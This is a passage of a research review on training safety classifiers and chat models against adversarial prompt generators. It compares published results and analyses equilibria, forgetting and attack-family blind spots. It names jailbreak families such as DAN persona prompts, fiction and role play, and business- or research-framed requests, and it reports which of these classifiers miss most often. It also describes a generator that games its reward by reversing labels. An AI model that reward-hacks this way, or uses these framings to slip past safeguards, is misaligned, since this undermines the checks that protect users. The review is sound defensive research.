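Suppose the generator starts with fiction prompts. The classifier becomes strict on fiction, and attack success falls to 10%. The generator switches to translations, which succeed 90% of the time, so the classifier uses its allowance of false alarms on translations instead of fiction. Fiction then works again, and the cycle repeats. This resembles mode hopping in GANs. Right after each update, the classifier stops 90% of the generator's current prompts, but a real attacker who tries both families can always find one that succeeds 90% of the time.

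The classifier can also divide its allowance. Let $s$ be the part it spends on fiction, $1-s$ the part it spends on translations, and $q$ the share of the generator's prompts that are fiction. If the catch rate rises in proportion to the allowance spent, the attack success rate is

$$R(s,q)=q\,(0.9-0.8s)+(1-q)\,(0.1+0.8s)$$

The rate is 50% whatever the generator writes if $s=\tfrac12$, and whatever the classifier does if $q=\tfrac12$. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so an even mixture on both sides is a Nash equilibrium. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Deng and colleagues apply to their own game, guarantees that an equilibrium exists here. Alternating best replies never reach it, because each side responds only to the other's latest move. A real classifier would probably do better than 50% by dividing its allowance, since the first prompts it flags in each family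 tend to be the most obvious attacks.

The limit on false alarms forces the trade-off. Without that limit, the classifier could stay strict on both families. A network too small to learn both families at once would have a similar trade-off.

Keeping old examples should dampen the cycle. DuoGuard's dataset grows each round, so after two rounds it would contain both families. Yu and colleagues retrain CHILLGuard, the Chinese classifier, from scratch each round, using only its seed data and the latest generator's rewrites.

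Yu and colleagues tested the scheme with classifiers of three sizes. The first round used rewrites from the untrained generator. The second used rewrites from a generator trained to fool the first-round classifier, either with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) or with a variant that adjusts the KL penalty during training.

| Training data | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
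|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 63.8 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| Seed data and untrained generator's rewrites | 77.4 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| Seed data and rewrites after ordinary DPO | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Seed data and rewrites after adjusted DPO | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

*F1 on CHILLGuard's own test set, from Yu and colleagues.*

With ordinary DPO, the smallest classifier did worse in the second round than in the first. Most of that loss was in one category, inaccurate or unhelpful content, where F1 fell from 68.1 to 53.9. The other four categories lost between one and four points. This could be forgetting in a classifier with little capacity, but the evidence is weak. Both larger classifiers improved under the same procedure, and the adjusted method caused no drop even though it also discarded the first-round rewrites. Two rounds are also too few to reveal a cycle.

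At every size, at least half of the total gain came from the untrained generator, before it had been rewarded for fooling the classifier. The test set came from the same data pipeline as the seed data, so the scores mostly measure performance on familiar kinds of text. On other Chinese datasets, Yu and colleagues report scores only for the finished classifiers. The largest classifier averaged an F1 of 77.1 on six sets of prompts, including its own, compared with 67.2 for PolyGuard, the best model from another developer. On three sets of chat-model replies, it averaged 79.2, behind LlamaGuard3's 83.3. The weaker result on replies may be partly because the generator had rewritten only prompts, but without scores for each round, readers cannot tell what the loop contributed to either result.

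### When training weakens the attack

In the two-family game, the generator always finds the weaker family. Real generators can fail to find it, and the classifier's training can itself cause that failure. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers trained against a cheap attack that takes a single step in the direction of the gradient. If $A_\theta(x)$ is the altered image that the attack produces from $x$ when the classifier has weights $\theta$, training lowers the loss on $A_\theta(x)$. The loss can fall because no nearby image fools the classifier any more. It can also fall because the attack has become bad at finding the images that do:

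$$L_\theta\big(A_\theta(x)\big)\;\ll\;\max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x}L_\theta(x')$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate minimum, and they found it in Inception v3, a large image classifier. Training cut its error rate under the single-step attack from 69.6% to 26.6%, close to its 22.0% error on ordinary images. Adding a small random step before the same attack raised the error rate back to 64.8%. The trained network's loss had become sharply curved around each image, so the gradient there no longer pointed toward a successful attack.

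Another test checked whether the classifier had become stronger or the attack weaker. Tramèr and colleagues used the adversarially trained network to compute attack images and showed them to a different network that had no adversarial training. That network misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the images computed with the original Inception v3, before adversarial training. The same network was tested both times, so the attack images must have been weaker. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same false robustness, proposes changes to the loss that prevent it, and reports that the resulting classifiers also resist multi-step attacks.

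Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by adding attacks computed on other, fixed networks, because the classifier being trained can't influence the strength of those attacks. With this change, the worst error rate under attacks transferred from unfamiliar networks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. They also warned that a learned generator might reach similar degenerate minima if either it or the classifier overpowered the other.

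Text generators learn from the classifier's verdicts rather than its gradient. In DuoGuard, a seed yields no preference pair if the classifier catches all eight rewrites. If a family of rewrites that still evades the classifier makes up 1% of the generator's output, 92% of seeds will have no rewrite from it. Once the classifier catches everything else, those seeds provide no training signal, and the generator may stop improving while that family still works. The generator's low success rate would then make the classifier look robust. Rewarding the generator with the classifier's exact loss avoids this stall because the loss still distinguishes near misses from clear failures, but that reward has a problem of its own.

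### Wrong labels in Apple's loop

Ilin and colleagues trained a classifier with 300 million parameters against a generator with 7 billion. They started with three public safety datasets, SALAD-Bench, ToxicChat and WildGuard, and removed examples that looked mislabeled. In the first stage, which used no reinforcement learning, they measured the classifier's loss on every training example and discarded the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors or outliers. They kept the remaining examples that had above-average loss, which they regarded as hard but learnable. They fine-tuned the generator on these examples, used it to write 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier on the new ones.

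Ilin and colleagues next rewarded the generator with the classifier's loss on each text it wrote. With PPO and REINFORCE, two standard reinforcement learning methods, the generator collapsed quickly when the rewards lacked variety. The published samples are endless code comments, strings of punctuation and single words repeated. Here the language itself broke down, whereas a generator that collapses onto one attack family still writes fluent, effective prompts. The team then switched to GRPO with a KL penalty and got readable text.

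The generator received separate instructions for writing harmful and harmless prompts, and the instruction determined each prompt's label. Ilin and colleagues read the output and found that the generator had learned to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa. One of the five "safe" prompts they published is plainly a request for a way to manipulate people. The others are mostly ordinary requests for research or writing, so the samples don't show how common the reversals were.

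The generator can get a higher reward by reversing labels than by writing difficult prompts. Suppose it writes a difficult prompt with the correct label, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 30%. The reward is $-\log 0.3=1.2$. If the generator instead writes an obviously harmful prompt and labels it "safe", a good classifier gives that label a probability of perhaps 1%, and the reward is 4.6. As the classifier improves, the reward falls for correctly labelled examples and rises for reversed ones. Training on the reversed examples then makes the classifier less confident about cases it had judged correctly.

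Ilin and colleagues tested each stage on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. They reported F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which measures how well the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, regardless of the cutoff for flagging.

| Classifier's training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
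| Plus examples after one round of reward training | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus examples after two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

*Results on ToxicChat, from Ilin and colleagues.*

The label reversals can't explain the first drop in F1, the largest in the table, because the generator had not yet received any reward for the classifier's loss. AUPR rose at that stage, so the classifier ranked texts better even though its decisions got worse, probably because its scores had shifted relative to the cutoff. The results on HarmBench fit this explanation. That test set contains only harmful prompts, so precision is always 1 and recall can be calculated from F1. Recall rose from about 72% to 78%, which suggests that the classifier had started to flag more texts of every kind. F1 also rose on WildGuard and the OpenAI benchmark. A developer might have recovered much of the lost F1 on ToxicChat by moving the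 cutoff.

In the last stage, AUPR fell below its starting value, which moving the cutoff would not have repaired. Reversed labels are a plausible cause, but repetitive output from the generator, or forgetting after repeated training on synthetic text, could have had the same effect. Ilin and colleagues did not relabel the generated examples, measure their variety or report repeated runs, and they tested the reward-trained versions only on ToxicChat. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can damage a classifier, but not how much of the damage came from a narrow generator.

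Filtering the generated data would directly test the labeling explanation. In a separate experiment, Ilin and colleagues kept only synthetic examples whose embeddings were close to those of real ToxicChat examples, and F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Selecting for similarity to a benchmark naturally helps on that benchmark, so the gain isn't evidence that the classifier would catch unfamiliar attacks.

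### What DuoGuard's theorem covers

DuoGuard also takes labels from the seeds, but Deng and colleagues check them. The original, untrained generator rates each rewrite for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They keep a rewrite of a harmless seed only if it scores at most 2, and a rewrite of a harmful seed only if it scores at least 3. A rewrite that fools the classifier but fails this check is never the better example in a preference pair, and is sometimes the worse one. If the ratings are right, this removes most of the incentive that Apple's generator exploited.

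The convergence theorem does not include this filter. Its proof begins with the classifier's best reply to a given generator. If $\rho(x,y)$ is the distribution of seeds and their labels, that reply is

$$p^*(y\mid\tilde x)=\frac{\sum_x\rho(x,y)\,p_\phi(\tilde x\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\sum_x\rho(x,y')\,p_\phi(\tilde x\mid x,y')}$$

The probability of "harmful" for a text is the share of its occurrences that come from harmful seeds. If the generator can't produce a text, that share is zero divided by zero, just as the optimal GAN discriminator is undefined where there are no images. The objective then has the same value whatever the classifier does with that text, so a classifier could label every such attack harmless and still be at equilibrium. Deng and colleagues rule this out by assuming a "non-degenerate" condition, under which every text has at least a minimum probability $\alpha$, so their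 theorem doesn't cover attacks the generator can't produce.

The proof of convergence asks for more. It requires

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}}<1$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the classifier may give to either label, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the constant $Z$ that normalizes the generator's distribution. With $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ can be at most $1/N$. With two labels, $\gamma$ can be at most ½. And since $Z$ never exceeds $\gamma^{-1/\beta}$, neither can $\delta$, which at best cancels the factor $\gamma^{1/\beta}$. The condition therefore implies $\beta>8N$.

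Even if texts were only two tokens long, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow ten billion of them, and $\beta$ would have to exceed 80 billion. Deng and colleagues trained with a $\beta$ of 0.01. At the value the proof needs, the penalty would keep the generator nearly identical to the untrained reference model. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the real loop may well converge, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

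With a very weak penalty, the equilibrium becomes undesirable. Each rewrite keeps its seed's label, whatever the rewrite means. A generator free to write anything would therefore do best by producing the same texts from harmful and harmless seeds. If half the seeds were harmful, the classifier could do no better than assign every text a 50% probability of being harmful. Reaching equilibrium is therefore not enough to produce a good classifier. The reference model and the harmfulness filter also have to keep each rewrite's meaning consistent with its label.

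### DuoGuard's results

DuoGuard nevertheless averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for a version of LlamaGuard3 sixteen times its size.

| Benchmark | Seed data included its training set | DuoGuard | LlamaGuard3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | Yes | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | No | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | No | 48.5 | 40.5 |
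| XSTest | No | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 70.8 | 79.0 |

*F1 on English benchmarks, from Deng and colleagues.*

DuoGuard won on both benchmarks whose training sets were among its seeds, and on two of the other four. It lost on XSTest, which was designed to expose excessive caution, and on the OpenAI benchmark, where Apple's classifier also did poorly. Its largest lead was on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic text, so familiarity with the benchmark can't explain all its success. However, the seeds did include several other collections of toxic comments.

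The loop helped most with languages. English made up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the first round's synthetic examples, and the scores for French, Spanish and German rose substantially after that round. The generator's narrowness did not prevent this, because Deng and colleagues named the target language in each instruction instead of relying on the reward to produce that coverage.

They had no comparable control over attack families, and one of their filters probably excluded some. It discarded any rewrite whose length differed from the seed's by more than 200 characters. It would therefore discard a short harmful request rewritten as part of a long story, so the classifier could learn about such prompts only from the seed data.

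## Tests of trained defenders on attacks they did not train on

Every defender misses some attacks, so a miss isn't enough to show a blind spot. Suppose developers train two classifiers in separate runs, and each misses 20% of harmful prompts. If the misses were independent, both classifiers would miss about 4% of the prompts. If they both missed the same 18%, and most of those prompts belonged to attack families that neither generator had produced, narrow training would be a likely cause. Failures suggest a systematic blind spot when they cluster in uncovered families and recur from run to run. The best evidence would come from adding the missing families to the training, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the failures disappeared.

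Researchers have rarely looked for all of this at once. They usually train one defender per setting and report one attack success rate per benchmark, and most benchmarks mix many attack families.

### DAN prompts and co-trained chat models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose generators settled on crime novels and similar framings, also used their method, AdvGRPO, to co-train a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, against a generator with twice as many parameters. They tested the chat model on existing collections of jailbreaks. Attack success fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, a synthetic set built from tactics that real users had tried. The smallest proportional drop, from 39.3% to 24.0%, was on DAN ("do anything now"), an older collection of prompts that tell a chat model to adopt a persona without rules.

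Training removed about three quarters of the successful attacks on the first two benchmarks but only two fifths of those on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the narrow attacks "may explain" the difference.

Some of their other results fit this explanation. The weakness recurred in three shorter runs with different random seeds, where DAN attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time on average, and in three variants of the training recipe, where the average was between 27% and 29%. The generator's size also mattered less for DAN than for WildJailbreak. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, 31.7% of WildJailbreak attacks and 25.7% of DAN attacks succeeded against the trained chat model. Doubling the generator's size cut the WildJailbreak rate by a third but barely changed the DAN rate. A larger generator that wrote better crime novels but no new kinds of attack would produce this pattern.

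However, attacks still worked about as often against the trained chat model on WildJailbreak (21.2%) as on DAN (24.0%). DAN stands out for how little the training helped. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured narrowing in generators trained against GPT-4.1, not in the co-training run that produced this chat model, and they never varied the generator's diversity alone.

Two similar projects trained chat models in other ways. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model writes attacks and learns to resist them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvGame, which uses two separate models and updates both at every step. AdvGame's judge picks the better of two replies, which tends to be more reliable than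 scoring each reply.

| Method | Chat model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | Llama 3.1-8B | 25.9 → 14.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 54.0 → 23.9 |
| AdvGame | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 |
| AdvGame | Llama 3.1-8B | 25.0 → 7.4 | 58.6 → 6.4 | 49.3 → 42.0 |

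*Attack success rate (%) before and after training, as each method's developers reported it.*

The changes within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the researchers used different judges and test procedures. For example, the untrained Qwen model's HarmBench rate ranges from 18.8% to 31.6%. When Paulus and colleagues retested a Qwen model that the Self-RedTeam team had released, they found no improvement on DAN (36.3% before and after). The released model may have come from an earlier version of the method, or the judge may explain the disagreement.

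Self-RedTeam reduced attack success on the Qwen model by 42% to 43% on all three benchmarks, so that model was not especially weak on DAN. Its generator also stayed fairly varied on held-out requests. No single tactic made up more than 30% of its attacks, whereas a generator trained against a frozen chat model used one tactic 86% of the time. This is what the diversity explanation predicts, although nearly half of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against the resulting chat model.

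The AdvGame results are harder to explain. Training removed almost 90% of WildJailbreak successes from both chat models, but it removed 72% of DAN successes from Qwen and only 15% from Llama. DAN attacks succeeded against the Llama model 42% of the time, compared with at most 7.4% for any other attack, which is the clearest gap in the table. The two runs used different chat models, generators and judges, and any of these could be responsible.

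Paulus and colleagues also trained several variants of the Qwen model. When they trained the generator only to format its output correctly, DAN success was 15.0%, compared with 10.3% for the full method, so most of the improvement from 36.3% did not require training the generator to attack better. Scoring replies one at a time instead of comparing them raised DAN success to 20.7%. Switching to GRPO, the algorithm Bullwinkel and colleagues used, raised it to 31.7%, though WildJailbreak success still fell to 22.3%. GRPO's tendency to narrow a generator could explain that gap, but training with GRPO was also unstable in this setup.

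Training with a GRPO generator doesn't always leave a chat model weak on DAN. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained both the generator and the chat model with GRPO, and report that the success rate of DAN attacks against Llama 3.1-8B fell from 51.7% to between 1% and 3%. Their generator had first learned 20 rewriting strategies from a prepared dataset, so it may have started with better coverage. However, the DAN success rate was just as low when they trained the chat model alone, and they usually evaluated with the same judge that had supplied the training reward. Because so many other factors influence the DAN results, they are weak evidence for or against an effect of diversity.

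### Protection against other generators

A chat model trained against one generator often becomes harder for other generators to attack. Paulus and colleagues tested their chat models with three well-known automated attacks. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a prompt in response to the target's replies. GCG uses the target's gradients to find a string of tokens, often unreadable, to add to the request.

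| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own generator | 55.6 → 11.3 | 34.4 → 9.7 |
| PAIR | 45.0 → 7.2 | 42.5 → 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 → 10.0 | 49.0 → 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 → 25.3 | 42.8 → 24.4 |

*Attack success rate (%) on HarmBench requests before and after AdvGame training, from Paulus and colleagues.*

On both chat models, training reduced the success rates of PAIR and TAP by at least the same proportion as that of AdvGame's own generator. This is substantial protection, since neither program was used in training and both adapted their prompts to the trained model. Training reduced GCG's success rate less, by 59% on Qwen and 43% on Llama. Paulus and colleagues had trained only on readable attacks because they thought a separate filter could catch improbable strings of text.

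Liu and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested three sizes of Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam. PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell by only 9% to 30%, and it still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model. Self-RedTeam's generator writes single prompts, so the training did not include multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming also plans its attacks with GPT-4o, a much larger model, so stronger attacks could explain part of the difference.

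A chat model that resists attacks from another generator may still be vulnerable to another attack family. PAIR and TAP also use language models to rewrite requests, and those models may tend to use the same fictional and professional framings as the generator used in training. If so, a chat model that learned to recognize only those framings would do well in both tests. Neither study breaks these results down by attack family, so this remains possible.

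### Held-out families in DARWIN

Qi and colleagues tested attack families more directly, with a classifier as the defender. Their method, DARWIN, trains Qwen3Guard, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters, for 20 rounds. DARWIN's generator draws on an explicit pool of disguise strategies, which grows from 50 to 200 during training.

The researchers kept some attack families out of both the pool and the classifier's training data so they could use them for testing. They grouped attacks into families by how they work, not by their wording, and used automatic and manual checks to remove close equivalents of the training material. They then wrote a fixed set of test prompts from 30 held-out strategies and 100 harmful requests.

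| Classifier | Success rate of held-out families |
|---|---|
| Early version, when the pool held 50 strategies | 54% |
| Final version, pool kept at 50 | 49% |
| Final version, pool expanded without feedback from the classifier | 38% |
| Final version, pool expanded with feedback | 26% |

*Results on attack families excluded from training, from Qi and colleagues.*

Further training on the same 50 strategies helped very little, so more training alone can't explain the improvement. Expanding the pool of strategies lowered the attack success rate by another 11 points, and using the classifier's verdicts to guide that expansion lowered it by 12 more. These results are the most direct evidence that wider coverage protects a classifier against attack families it was not trained on.

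A new strategy had to succeed often against a small chat model before it could enter the pool, so the larger pool may have contained stronger attacks as well as more kinds of them. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The published results also average over all the held-out families. A rate of 26% could mean that the defender has blind spots, with a few families nearly always succeeding and the rest almost never, or that about a quarter of attacks from every family succeed.

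The result is more surprising given how few disguised harmful prompts the classifier trained on. Each round of 500 examples included only 25 of them, for a total of 500 over 20 rounds, or two or three for each of the 200 strategies in the final pool. A classifier could hardly memorize every disguise from so few examples, so it probably learned something that many of them share.

Qi and colleagues also compared versions with equal budgets and numbers of training examples on nine public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard, the starting point, missed 15.3% of harmful prompts on average. Training on a fixed dataset written by the final generator reduced this to 10.4%. When the generator attacked the current classifier in every round using a fixed pool of strategies, the miss rate was 9.7% with 100 strategies and 7.5% with 200. Expanding the pool without feedback from the classifier gave 8.3%, and the full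 method gave 5.0%. The fixed pool of 200 thus did better than the pool that grew without this feedback, which suggests that adding strategies is not enough if they don't target the classifier's current weaknesses.

The harmless prompts in DARWIN's training data, half of them disguised, also had a large effect on how many harmless requests the classifier let through. The full classifier let through 98.8% of the questions in PIQA, a set of everyday questions about the physical world. A version trained without the disguised harmless prompts let through 81.5%, and one trained without any harmless prompts let through 58.2%. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the corresponding figures were 80%, 59% and 25%.

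Both of the stripped-down classifiers caught more harmful prompts than the full one, but mainly because they flagged more prompts of every kind. A developer who looked only at missed attacks would have preferred them. The same problem could affect the results on the held-out families, because the published success rates have no matching false positive rates for harmless prompts in the same disguises. DARWIN's good results on ordinary harmless prompts make it unlikely that a general increase in flagging explains the whole improvement.

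Qi and colleagues looked for forgetting by saving the generator and the classifier at seven stages and testing every generator against every classifier on HarmBench. Later classifiers resisted earlier generators better, so there was no sign of forgetting in this run. But later generators were more effective against earlier classifiers. For example, the generator with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the classifier saved when the pool had 50.

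### New attackers against finished defenders

A defender can resist every attack generated during its training and still fail against a new attacker. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, encountered a version of this problem in 2022 with people as the generator. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors searched for passages the classifier missed, which the researchers then added to its training data. With a tool that suggested edits, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a miss before this adversarial training and 26 minutes after it. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

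Redwood was more pessimistic in its follow-up later that year, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The researchers could still find failures by sampling stories at random, and adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on those stories or eliminated the most egregious mistakes. A classifier can therefore become harder for its training attackers to fool without failing less often on ordinary inputs. The researchers thought poor choices in their training process might explain these results, so the project doesn't show that the approach can't work.

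Go-playing programs are not classifiers or chat models, but they provide a cleaner test because the rules decide who won and no judge is needed. In 2022, researchers found that KataGo, which is far stronger than any human player, could lose to an otherwise weak opponent that lured it into misjudging a ring-shaped group of stones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training on positions built by hand to show the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every version.

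Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped trap, which training had covered. The programs had learned to handle the examples in training without learning to evaluate ring-shaped groups in general. A classifier could likewise miss new variants of a family it had trained on, and counting the families in its training data would not reveal this. Tseng and colleagues called for more diverse training and for methods that generalize better from each example.

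In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) reported one of the sharpest improvements by a chat model against the generator used to train it. They started from a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. The generator, which drew on strategies from ten research papers, initially succeeded on 73% of requests. After two rounds of training, it succeeded on 7%.

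The successful attacks changed in type as well as number. Before the first update to the chat model, fiction and role play made up about a quarter of the successes (a figure caption in the paper says a majority). Afterward they made up less than 5%, and the largest groups were technical language stripped of context (24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (22%). The chat model had apparently learned to resist fiction and role play but was still vulnerable to other types of attack. These figures are shares of successes, not success rates, so they would also change if the generator wrote less fiction.

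Qi and colleagues later used DARWIN's generator to attack the released models from this project and from *MAGIC*, allowing up to 60 tries per request. The attacks succeeded on 92% of requests against Wang and colleagues' chat model, and on 97% to 100% against Wen and colleagues' three models.

Part of the gap between 7% and 92% comes from the number of tries. Wang and colleagues gave their generator eight tries per request. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 7% in eight tries would become about 42% in 60. The rest must come from stronger or more varied attacks, different requests, or a different judge. By the same arithmetic, 92% in 60 tries requires a chance of only about 4% per try, so most individual attempts on the chat model still failed. The smallest *MAGIC* model did much worse, since the generator needed fewer than three tries on average.

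These results show that the co-trained chat models are not robust in general. Qi and colleagues didn't report which attack families succeeded, so the results don't identify a blind spot. They also didn't run the attacks on the models before co-training, so we can't tell how much protection co-training added.

### Ten classifiers on newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard, the classifier DARWIN starts from, had the largest reported drop on unfamiliar attacks, from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young considered it the best at generalizing.

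Accuracy is misleading for this comparison because it counts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are. A classifier that passes almost everything scores respectably on the public set and terribly on the new one, even if it misses the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young also published each classifier's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which makes it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set.

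| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

*Accuracy from Young. The last two columns are estimates derived from Young's figures, with ranges because the results on the ten new harmless prompts are unknown.*

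LlamaGuard's apparent drop of 26 points almost disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite Guardian also performed about the same on both sets, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. Granite Guardian's gap is small more because it started low than because it can recognize new attacks. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did get much worse, and the mixture of prompts can't explain that.

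Contamination might explain why Qwen3Guard did worse on the new prompts. If its developers trained it on prompts from the public datasets, the 91% score overstates its ability even on familiar kinds of attack, and the score on the new prompts is more accurate. Young suspects this but acknowledges that it "cannot be definitively proven". Developers would learn little about missing attack families from a drop caused by contamination, because the classifier would do worse on any prompt it had not already seen.

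The new prompts also differ in style from the older public ones. Many present a request as corporate business or research, whereas the public prompts tend to state their harmful purpose openly. Even a classifier trained without contamination could fail on the new prompts because it had seen few requests framed this way. Testing classifiers on newly written prompts in the older styles would help separate the two explanations. A contaminated classifier should fail on those too, but one that lacked only the business and research framings should not.

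The scores also depend on the prompts' difficulty and labels. Young's team wrote the new set, choosing styles they expected to work. One published prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but agreement within a team doesn't establish which prompts a classifier should flag. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, which is larger than Granite Guardian's drop but far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's.

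Together, the classifiers missed 87% of the harmful requests presented as corporate business and 74% of those presented as research, compared with 45% to 46% of those in two public jailbreak collections. The classifiers came from several organizations, so these failures recurred across separately trained models. The failures could still share a cause, because developers often train on the same public datasets. Most of the classifiers learned from fixed data, not from a co-trained generator, so the study shows that classifiers can share weak spots, but not that generators created them.

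The classifiers also missed some well-known attacks. At least seven of the ten failed on the same 291 prompts, most of which were research-framed requests or role-play jailbreaks, including DAN prompts that had been public for years.

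## How to tell robustness from limited coverage

When nearly all of a generator's prompts fail, the classifier may be robust, or the generator may not write the kinds of prompt that would succeed. Breaking the miss rate down by attack family separates the two cases. Let $q_k$ be the share of the generator's prompts that belong to family $k$, $w_k$ the share of real attackers' prompts that do, and $m_k$ the classifier's miss rate on that family. The miss rate that developers measure in training and the one they get after release are then

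$$R_{\text{measured}}=\sum_k q_k m_k\qquad\qquad R_{\text{deployed}}=\sum_k w_k m_k$$

Suppose there are five families, and the generator writes only two of them.

| Family | Share of the generator's prompts | Classifier's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 4% |
| C | 0% | 40% |
| D | 0% | 55% |
| E | 0% | 70% |

*An invented example.*

The measured miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4%, or 1.3%. An attacker who spread attempts evenly over the five families would get through 34% of the time, and one who found the weakest family and kept using it would get through 70% of the time.

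*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) similarly divides a model's accuracy into one part for situations with enough training examples and another for the rest. In the example, 40% of the evenly spread attempts fall in families A and B, where the classifier misses an average of 2.5%, and 60% fall in the other three, where it misses an average of 55%. Even if further training eliminated every miss in A and B, the deployed miss rate would fall only from 34% to 33%.

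Both formulas use the same $m_k$, which assumes that attackers' prompts in a family are no harder to catch than the generator's. That may be optimistic, since the Go-playing program KataGo kept losing to new versions of a trap it had trained against.

### A bound that fails for missing families

For any family that the generator writes, $w_k m_k$ equals $q_k m_k$ multiplied by the ratio $w_k/q_k$. Replacing every ratio with the largest one gives a bound:

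$$R_{\text{deployed}}\;\le\;\Big(\max_k\frac{w_k}{q_k}\Big)\,R_{\text{measured}}$$

If attackers used only A and B, in equal numbers, the largest ratio would be 0.5/0.1, or 5. The bound would be 6.5%, and the true rate 2.5%. This bound is a special case of one that *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proves for models whose test data come from a different source than their training data. The paper also shows that the general bound is almost tight. The error comes close to it when the test data concentrate on inputs that the model gets wrong, as attackers' prompts tend to.

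One rare family can make the largest ratio enormous. Suppose C makes up 1% of attackers' prompts but only 0.01% of the generator's, while A and B are about as common in both. The ratio for C is 100, and the bound exceeds 100%. Mansour and colleagues' general inequality also allows an averaged ratio:

$$R_{\text{deployed}}\;\le\;\sqrt{R_{\text{measured}}\sum_k\frac{w_k^2}{q_k}}$$

This gives about 16%, which is still far above the true rate of 1.7% but at least informative.

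Both bounds become infinite if attackers use a family that the generator never writes. More prompts from the same generator can't help, because the measured rate would be the same whether the classifier caught all of family C or none of it. If attackers were spread evenly across the families, the developer could conclude only that the deployed miss rate lies between 1% and 61%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no method can consistently estimate a model's error on a new distribution if part of that distribution lies outside the old one.

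An infinite bound doesn't mean that the classifier will fail. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that such analyses are often too pessimistic, because two datasets can share no inputs and still be related in ways that a model can learn. DuoGuard, for example, scored better in Spanish and German after training on French. But the developer can't tell from the generator's prompts whether the classifier has learned such a relationship.

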